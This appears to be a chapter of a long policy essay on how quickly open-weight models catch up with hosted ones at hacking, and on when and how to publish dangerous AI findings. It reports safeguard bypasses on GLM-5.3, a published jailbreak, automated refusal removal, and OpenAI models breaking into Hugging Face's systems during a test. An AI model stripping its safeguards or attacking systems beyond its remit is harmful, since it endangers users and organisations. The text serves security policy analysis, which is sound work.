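By 2026 two students could not have afforded to replicate a leading model. The nearest public equivalents came from companies that publish their models' weights, most of them Chinese. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far these models trail the best hosted ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each open model with hosted models that had similar scores and counts the months between their release dates, which is close to a direct measurement of $L$.

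The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program or a website. AISI intended 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for people with three to ten years', and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro's score between those of Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, so its lag may be slightly longer than five months.

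The second test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model at hacking, so on this test V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best hosted models.

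AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from the stronger open model. AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, partly because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also stop partway because it loses track of a long plan, which isn't specifically a hacking weakness.

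The open models were also cheaper. The table compares costs at the developers' advertised prices. For short tasks, it includes only those that both models solved every time.

| Open model | Hosted model | Cost per short task (open / hosted) | Cost per network run (open / hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

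V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 per short task. An attacker who can make about 45 attempts for the price of one may accept a slightly worse model. But the low price matters less on the network, where V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a short task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering a program, and the testers asked again. They made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than they reported.

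In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that the July study did not predict whether or when open models would make the same jump, because it compared them with hosted models from February or earlier.

### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

The first evidence came within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July as a hosted model and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

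On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

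Kimi K3 was closer on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It also completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so an open model did it about three months later. The best hosted models completed all 32 steps in six or seven attempts out of ten.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models but not on Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. The comparison is fair as a measure of capability, but a criminal using the public versions would have found the American models much less helpful than these scores suggest.

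Moonshot published the weights, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3 and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model sustained long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the same challenges. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing that Irregular could verify.

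Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, because both models could build complete attack programs without human help. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making unprotected models look dangerous, but CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

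A demonstration by the research group Epoch AI supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can do real damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Using $1,000 worth of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attacker could have read a victim's files once the victim loaded a web page. $D$ stands for this kind of harm, which occurs when a fix exists but users don't have it yet.

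Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts GLM-5.3 a little lower than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 points, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on these scores, and seems to count back from October, when Epoch AI published it. AISI's method of counting from release to release gives a gap of about five months, from March to August. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

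On 8 December AISI reported a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot launched on 23 October and released as open weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a hosted Anthropic model from June, on three new networks with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the next, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest. With so few attempts, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the models.

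A successful run with Kimi cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success. The models had to get around antivirus software, but no staff or automated systems responded to the attack, so a real attack would probably cost more.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed shortly after. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. The April 2026 jump therefore seems to have reached public weights in four to seven months, with four being the figure if one accepts Anthropic's view of GLM-5.3 and seven if one counts only Kimi K3.1 Pro.

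Hosted models have improved in the meantime. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the hardest network in every completed run. AISI expects open models to reach this level during 2027.

A model with public weights can still be too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That would fill the memory of about 18 large data-centre processors. Most people will use the model through a company that runs it for them, and that company can in principle watch for misuse. A well-funded criminal group can avoid this monitoring by renting the hardware and running the model itself.

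### Estimates outside hacking

Most estimates of the general gap are around four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, whose general index combines many tests. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

A lag in months can represent very different gaps in ability. By Mozilla's figures, the task length for hosted models doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that the best hosted model can handle tasks

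$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long as the best open one. If the task length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, makes this point when arguing that the model was probably six months behind and at least four. That was fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now".

The lowest estimate comes from Hugging Face's review of the year, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), gives the estimate as 2 to 5 months, based on a leaderboard that combines several tests. The figure may be low because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but also because developers can tune their models for well-known public tests. Both thezvi and Clark suspected that Kimi K3 did better on such tests than in ordinary use.

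*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that no single set of tests works for models of every period. Once most models can answer nearly all the questions in an old test, the gap between them seems to disappear, even if one is much better at newer, harder work.

| Source | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
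| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network, best open model | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three newer simulated networks | About 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | General ability | About 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| thezvi, on Kimi K3 | Overall judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
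| Reynolds, November 2026 | Combined leaderboard | 2–5 |

The general figures are a poor guide for a decision about one dangerous capability. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page in one go, so there was no lag on that task. Kimi K3 came close to the leading models on many general tests, but scored less than half as much as they did at building attack programs. The holder of a restricted capability should test open models on that capability, and repeat the test each time a major one comes out.

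### How followers catch up

One way for other developers to catch up is to train a model on a hosted model's answers, as the makers of Alpaca did. This is called distillation, and it can save them much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers.

In July Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of the five weeks before Kimi K3's launch, which raises some doubt that Moonshot distilled that version. It doesn't rule it out, because fine-tuning on saved answers can take very little time.

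The Decoder suggested that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain few good examples of hacking. If so, a safeguard against misuse also slowed down a competitor. This is a reasonable guess, but Kimi K3's results would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. Any slowdown was brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks three months later.

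Restricted access should slow distillation more than safeguards do, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Selling a model widely should therefore shorten $L$, at least for whatever the safeguards let through.

Competitors can also develop a restricted capability independently. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so the leader's closest competitor did not need a leak to reach a similar level. Knowing that a capability is possible also helps a competitor decide where to spend its money. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made the new model by giving Kimi K3 much more training by trial and error, rather than starting from scratch. Kimi K3's weights were already public, so another company with enough computing power could have tried the same thing.

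### Whether it matters who goes first

People who want to publish something dangerous often argue, sometimes correctly, that somebody else will soon do it anyway. When the US government objected to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic answered that other public models could already find the same flaws. If that was true, $L$ had already passed and the jailbreak added little. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-2 after August 2019.

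More often the equivalent is still months away, and those months can be valuable. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and the defenders among them used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Some of those flaws may not have been fixed, and nobody has shown how many of them attackers would have used. But if a company had published the weights in April, reasoning that someone else would do it by autumn, defenders would have lost that time.

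The argument also assumes that other developers have no choice about what they release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. Judging by AISI's results, this had little effect. The model refused none of the tasks and performed as well as Mythos 5, though it might have done even better with the data left in. Still, Moonshot evidently thought about what to release, and another developer might limit the capability more effectively.

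How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on how many others could publish the same thing. Suppose that five could do so within six months, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If each other developer independently has a 30 per cent chance of publishing the capability, the chance that at least one does so is 30 per cent with one other developer and about 83 per cent with five. Restraint is therefore much more likely to work when there is only one. If all five hear that publication is inevitable and this raises each one's chance to 60 per cent, the chance that at least one publishes rises to 99 per cent, so belief in the prediction helps bring about publication.

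A short $L$ makes the decision less important, but it does not make release more attractive, because it shortens the period of extra benefit as well as the period of extra misuse. If an equivalent will be public in four months, publishing now gives both honest users and criminals only four extra months with the capability. The developer still has to judge whether the benefits in those months would be larger than the harm, including any harm that continues afterwards because defenders did not have enough time to prepare.

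## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

A publication that brings a capability forward by a few months also gives defenders earlier access to it, and they may learn something that helps them protect people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from computer security.

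The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and letting outsiders see what a laboratory is doing. A finding that helps attackers more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publication adds little if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by only the most capable attackers. A government's propaganda agency may employ people who can rebuild a language model from a paper, but most fraudsters don't. Even people who can rebuild a model might never have thought of the idea themselves.

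Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they come across the work and understand it, how much money, equipment and further knowledge they need, and how easily they can adapt defensive knowledge for attacks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of tools that detect software flaws, which can also help attackers find flaws to exploit.

The people who gain most are those with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone" and draw it as a curve. A simple way to calculate it is

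$$\text{gain} = P(\text{can apply it}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{would have had it anyway})\bigr).$$

Someone's gain from publication can be measured as their chance of making the published method work multiplied by their chance of not finding it alone. In an invented example, a beginner with a 5 per cent chance of making the method work and no chance of finding it alone gains 0.05. A competent programmer with an 80 per cent chance of making it work and a 10 per cent chance of finding it alone gains 0.72. A leading expert who could certainly make it work, but had a 90 per cent chance of finding it anyway, gains only 0.10.

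Each part of a publication helps different people. The idea matters most to strong researchers who had nearly found it themselves. Code matters more to weaker programmers, since strong ones could write it from the paper, and weights matter to people who can't afford to train a model. Withholding the code may only delay attackers, because other people often write their own version after reading the paper. The refusal finding went from a research paper in 2024 to a program that runs with one command in late 2025.

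### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe start with the same two questions for defenders. A publication may give defenders an idea for a fix or only warn them of a problem. A warning is valuable when it points to one of many hidden flaws, but it adds nothing when a technology has one obvious misuse. Large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers, may also have made the discovery themselves.

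The next factor is how many more people will work on a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers are easier to publish than defence papers. An attack paper only has to show that one trusted system fails, while a defence paper has to show that a method withstands every attack the researchers tried, and someone may break that method the following year. Publishing an attack may therefore lead to more work on attacks than on fixes.

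Extra effort helps only if a fix is possible. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

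### Why software flaws are a favourable case

Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim is that publication tends to be safer for software flaws than for AI research. A software company can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less.

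Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than code. In one case, criminals telephoned a company using an AI-generated copy of its chief executive's voice. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which few would want to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people.

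Attackers can also use a detector to test their own work. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that had already got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many such articles. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

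Even for software, attacks increase after a flaw is disclosed. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaws they exploited. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, 15 of which had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

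That range is a poor measure of harm. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. A detection also means the antivirus program recognised the attack, so many of the later attacks presumably failed. Attackers already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, which isn't true of most flaws that researchers disclose. The study does establish that many criminals watch for disclosures, but it doesn't compare these flaws with ones that stayed secret.

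AI has since changed the balance for software in two ways. Silvanovich (2026), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Publishing a patch therefore puts everyone who hasn't installed it at risk. But attackers are also more likely to find an unpublished flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports this increase in independent discovery. Both organisations are giving software makers less time to fix flaws before publishing them, though Anthropic will allow longer for flaws that are still slow to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

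The figures for actual attacks are less dramatic. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45 per cent in six months. Exploitation was not usually immediate, though it is sensible to plan as if it will be. However, these figures end in June, before the release of the open models that are best at hacking.

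### Five cases

The table applies the framework to five of the earlier cases. The entries rely on hindsight, and someone deciding at the time would have had to guess many of them.

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Refusal finding | DeepNude | HexStrike AI | Leaked general-purpose weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have had it anyway? | A few | Partly | A few | Many, soon | Most, within months |
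| Can attackers use it? | Nearly all | Few, then nearly all | Nearly all | Some | Many |
| Would defenders have had it anyway? | Sometimes | Probably not | Yes | Mostly | Some |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Do more people work on a fix? | Few | Some | Some, years later | Few | Unclear |
| Does a fix exist? | For that prompt | Not yet | No | Usually | Depends on the misuse |
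| Is the fix easy to spread? | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the misuse |
| Who gains more? | Defenders, if the developer hears first | Probably attackers | Attackers | Unclear | Unclear |

A few persistent users find their own jailbreaks, but most people never would. Once a jailbreak is published, anyone can paste it in. Publication adds few people who can help defend the model, because only the developer's staff can change it. The developer may already have found the jailbreak through an automated search, and can otherwise reproduce it from the prompt. Its staff can then block that prompt for every user of the model at once, though reworded versions may still work. Telling the developer privately provides most of the same defensive benefit.

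**Refusal finding.** Attackers could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, and few could apply the paper's method until Heretic automated it. Developers knew that safeguards were fragile, but they probably didn't know that refusals depended on one internal feature, which they can now study in their own models. Some researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering, though fine-tuning alone would have given them reason to. No such safeguard is reliable yet, and a better one would not protect copies that people have already downloaded. Publication seems to have helped attackers more so far, but this verdict is uncertain because nobody knows how much the paper's explanation of refusal will help in designing later safeguards.

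DeepNude is the easiest case to judge because almost every factor favours the attacker. Few of the people who used the app could have built it themselves. The public already knew about fake pornography, so the app gave little new warning. A woman whose photo somebody had altered could not protect herself by owning the app. Lawmakers acted against such images, but the American law requiring their removal came six years after the app's release. Nothing stops a person from altering a photo they already have, and every site the picture reaches has to remove it separately.

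HexStrike AI runs programs that security testers already had, and they can use it to check their own networks. A competent programmer could have built something similar, and CyberStrikeAI appeared within months. Google saw a state-linked group trying HexStrike, though nobody has shown how much it helps beginners. It reveals no new flaws, so it gives few people anything new to fix. Patches exist for many of the flaws it can attack, but each owner has to install them, and some are slow to do so. Whether it helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether owners test their systems before attackers do, which nobody has measured.

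Even if LLaMA's weights had not leaked, most people who wanted a model like it would have had one by July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. With the leak, many could run LLaMA within weeks. Approved researchers already had access, and the leak let others study the model too. Thousands of people then worked on it, but mostly to improve it, so it is unclear how many worked on protection. The model can be misused in many ways, so no single fix exists. An email company can update its spam filter for everyone, but a convincing message from someone posing as a relative is much harder to stop. An analyst would have to apply the framework to each misuse separately and then add up the results. The total would still exclude the privacy and low cost that many users wanted, because they aren't security benefits.

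Shevlane and Dafoe don't say how much weight each factor should have, which matters when the factors conflict. They don't conflict for DeepNude, but for HexStrike, two careful people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether Osama should have published it.

### The case for openness

A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they argue that people who rely on secrecy tend to feel safer than they are, and that other designers can't learn from mistakes that are kept secret.

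Bilge and Dumitras provide some of the best evidence for this view. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Eleven of the 18 were not previously known to have been exploited that early. While a flaw is secret, victims have no patch, and antivirus programs usually can't recognise the attack.

Attackers also share what they know. For example, some ChatGPT users traded jailbreaks privately on Discord. A researcher who had found one of those jailbreaks and told nobody would have kept it from the developer but not from the attackers, who already had it.

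Outside safety research often requires access to a model's weights. The researchers who found the refusal feature had to look inside models and change them, and so did those who showed that supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards fail. Customers of a hosted model can't do either. Without such research, the public would have to rely on developers' own claims about how well their safeguards work.

Openness can also help during an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the log with hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7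 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It did work in hours that would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left the company. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had also used the Chinese model to detect the attack. In its own account, the company says that AI helped detect the intrusion, but it mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. That analysis established what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, which is valuable but different from stopping an attack.

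OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the break-in during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Because these were not open models, keeping GLM-5.2's weights private would have hindered the defenders without affecting the attacker.

Access to a hosted model was another way to help the defenders. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets vetted organisations use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had been in the programme in early July, it might not have needed an open model, though it would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. SANS, which trains security staff, says that applying for an exception is not an adequate fallback and recommends testing an open-weight model before an attack. Hugging Face gives similar advice, but adds that its experience is not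 an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The permissiveness that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attack programs. A month after the intrusion, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Publication also helps only some defenders. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice, but a small hospital probably would not.

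None of this requires publishing everything immediately. Hall and colleagues note that security researchers generally prefer to disclose a flaw in stages. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the problems those people find.

### A rule for the whole field

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. They take into account what attackers would have discovered themselves, but not what they would have learned from other researchers' papers. Instead, they want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

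The argument is strongest when the other researchers reason the same way. If ten groups would all prefer that nobody published, but each assumes the others will, all ten will publish.

The students who replicated GPT-2 wanted to show that withholding it was futile because an attacker could easily replicate it too. They showed that replication was feasible. But no attacker is known to have published a copy before they did, so their release made the full model available to people who could not have built it.

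The objection to waiting is that a researcher controls only one paper. If a company in another country will release an equivalent next month anyway, waiting prevents at most a month of misuse and may give defenders a month less warning. A rule for the whole field works only if most of the field follows it, but AI developers work under different laws and compete with each other.

Researchers deciding whether to publish should consider whether an equivalent method is already in print, because withholding a paper can't keep a method from attackers who can already read it. Shevlane and Dafoe go too far in asking researchers to ignore this. A prediction that other researchers will publish should count for much less, because those researchers may be making the same prediction. The question of what the whole field should publish is also better suited to a conference, a funder or a large laboratory,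 whose decisions cover many papers, than to a single researcher who has good evidence that someone else will soon release similar work.

Any such rule must also specify which research it covers. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, because a single paper can look harmless. Some people thought GPT-2 was safe because its text was hard to steer, but within months other researchers had built models that could write an article to fit a given headline. Research on generating images helped people put celebrities' faces into pornography, but a rule broad enough to have caught this use early would have restricted much harmless work on images.

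A rule could instead cover only parts of a publication. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that researchers already often leave out the models, data or code that others would need to replicate their work. Withholding a ready-made tool while publishing the idea would harm science less than suppressing the paper, though the history of the refusal finding suggests that somebody may build the tool anyway.

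Strict rules could also drive risky research out of sight. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) raised this possibility but still favoured stricter norms and a review board, because papers rejected by respected journals usually get little attention. That was a more reasonable expectation in 2020 than it is now, when a jailbreak or a program for stripping safeguards can reach thousands of users without appearing in a journal.

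## Ways to disclose a dangerous finding or release a model

Someone who discovers how to defeat a safeguard or trains a model that can break into networks has several options between publishing everything and telling nobody. The table lists them from most to least open.

| Option | Who learns what, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone learns everything at once | The 2024 paper on how models refuse requests |
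| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix the flaw learn first, everyone else after an agreed delay | Software flaws found by Anthropic's models |
| Staged release | Everyone gets the whole capability eventually, in steps | GPT-2 in 2019, GLM-5.3 in 2026 |
| Tiered access | Everyone can read a summary, and vetted applicants get the details | Microsoft's study of DNA screening |
| Hosted access only | Customers can use the model but never get its weights | Claude Fable 5 |
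| Withholding | Nobody outside learns anything unless it leaks | EternalBlue, until 2017 |

Full publication doesn't require anyone's cooperation. It prevents the developer from suppressing the finding and reaches defenders the finder doesn't know. It fails when attackers can use the finding before anyone has a fix.

### Telling the developer first

Coordinated disclosure gives the people who can fix a flaw time to do so before it becomes public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the software industry's convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is released if the patch comes out within those 90 days. The deadline keeps a company from ignoring the report indefinitely, and the delay after the patch gives users time to install it.

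AI developers have no settled custom for handling reports of flaws. People who find flaws tend to email the developer and hear nothing, or shame the company on social media, and neither reliably gets the flaw fixed. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three remedies that Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and others proposed that year. They want a standard report form, with rules of conduct such as doing no harm to users. They also want companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms discourage such testing. Their third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and keep a public record of how each developer responded. Sharing reports would be particularly useful for jailbreaks, because one that works on one company's model often works on others.

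*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only one system gave guidance on child abuse images, although a tester who saves such an image as evidence may be committing a crime.

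The researchers then built a form with six required fields. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once. Testers tried it on real flaws they had found earlier. The form should save reporters a lot of effort, but it can't make a developer respond. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* adds that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, by rules outsiders can't see, and that most existing reporting channels demand overly broad secrecy agreements. A researcher who signs one may lose the right to publish if the company does nothing, and that right is the main reason for a deadline.

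The choice of whom to tell first also affects the response, because a government may order a shutdown where a developer might release a patch. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 followed a finding by Amazon researchers, but the government's order gave no specific details of its concern, according to the Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Coordinated disclosure works only if somebody can fix the flaw for the people it affects. A developer can fix a hosted model but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting 90 days to publish a method for stripping safeguards from downloaded models would therefore mostly delay its use.

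### Releasing in steps

Staged release gives the developer a chance to stop if an early step goes badly. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and Z.AI did the same with GLM-5.3 over a much shorter period. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights last.

Staged release fails if people learn nothing between the stages or don't have time to act on what they learn. Z.AI held back the GLM-5.3 weights for about two weeks. In Anthropic's experience, maintainers take two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw in open-source software, and users then have to install the patch. The delay was therefore too short to prepare for the model, though it may have been long enough to test it.

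### Details for vetted readers

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers found, in computer-based studies, that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening missed them. The researchers told screening companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers in confidence, and worked with partners for ten months on testing methods and patches. They published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the patches were in wide use and nearly two years after the project began. The customary wait before disclosing a software flaw is 90 days.

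The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything public so that other people could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. Anyone can read the paper, but a non-profit called IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science) holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Those approved sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules also allow material to be declassified when the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

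This seems to be the best model so far for disclosing a dangerous finding that has a workable fix. A limited number of companies do the screening, so they could install the patches without the public knowing why. Microsoft says companies have adopted the patches globally, though it doesn't say how many haven't.

Tiered access fails if an approved reader passes the material on, as the employee who leaked Mistral's model did. It can also fail because a skilled reader can still learn from a careful summary that the weakness exists and is worth looking for. The committee may also turn away honest researchers who have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

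A similar scheme could apply to AI tools themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiering access by risk, so that only the more dangerous tools need strict checks. Vetting users also makes it possible to oversee what they do, but if approved users can download a tool's weights, that oversight depends on their honesty.

### Project Glasswing

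In April 2026 Anthropic used restricted hosting to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners that build or maintain important software could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own code. Anthropic said it kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

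Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has gone much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws its models find there.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
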